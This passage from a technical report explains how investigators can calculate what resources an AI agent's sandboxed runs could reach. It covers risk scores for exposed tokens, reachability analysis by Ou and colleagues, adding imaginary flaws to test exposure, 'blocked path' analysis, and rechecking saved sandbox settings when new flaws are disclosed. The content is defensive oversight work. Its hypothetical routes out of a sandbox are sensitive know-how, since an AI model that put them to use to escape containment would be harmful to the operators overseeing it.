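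Suppose the operator gives the repository a weight of 50 and the test website a weight of 5, and thinks there is a 2% chance that someone copied the token. The expected impact is 0.02 × 55, or 1.1. Another token with a 1% chance of exposure and a total weight of 400 would score 4, so it deserves attention first. Because the weights and probabilities are guesses, the score is useful for setting priorities but not for deciding that a reachable key can stay in use.

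The calculation can also reduce false alarms. Ou and colleagues tested their software on part of a real network with seven hundred users. A scan found four flaws on the workstations, but only one gave outsiders a way in. Exploiting the other three required an account on the machine, and the administrators trusted everyone who had one. They fixed the flaw that let outsiders in and avoided restarting machines that had been running for months.

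### When the calculated reach is too small

The calculation misses routes through unknown flaws, like those in OpenAI's package service, and through functions the investigator doesn't know about, like the file uploads to Anthropic's API.

An investigator can estimate how much depends on each component by assuming that it has a flaw and repeating the calculation. Software by Ou and colleagues does this by adding an imaginary flaw to one program at a time, or to each combination of two, and reporting which protected data an intruder could then reach. For 1,000 machines running 20 kinds of software, this took 12 seconds with one flaw and 273 seconds with two.

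In run 431, a flaw in the sandbox would expose the host's files, and a flaw in the package mirror would expose whatever the mirror could connect to. These resources should stay off the "reachable" list, because almost anything is reachable if enough components fail. A separate list of resources that a single flaw would expose shows which components the operator should check first.

When no route exists, another Amazon tool looks for a "blocked path", a route that would be complete if certain settings were different. *Debugging Network Reachability with Blocked Paths*, by Bayless, Backes and colleagues, presents this as a way to repair connections that should work. An investigator could use the same method to find which settings each "not reachable" answer depends on. If only one setting kept the script from reaching a customer database, it is worth confirming that the setting was in force.

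When researchers disclose a new flaw, the investigator can add it as a fact and recalculate what the affected runs could reach. If a kernel flaw would have let code leave the sandbox in run 431, the new result lists the host's files as reachable, along with any keys in them and everything those keys unlock. The original result was correct under the rules recorded at the time, so the investigator should keep both results and date them.

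Working out what a tool call could reach requires the saved settings. The scanner that Ou and colleagues used collected a machine's settings and checked them for flaws in a single step, so each new advisory meant scanning every machine again. They thought it better to separate the two steps and check new advisories against settings already on file. A destroyed sandbox can't be scanned again, so new advisories can only be checked against its saved settings.

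Some disclosures will also need new rules. The software by Ou and colleagues covered 84% of the Red Hat Linux flaws in the database they used. It could not handle flaws that only leak or alter data, partly because the public descriptions did not specify which data was at risk. For such a flaw, an investigator has to read the advisory and work out by hand which pairs the flaw adds.
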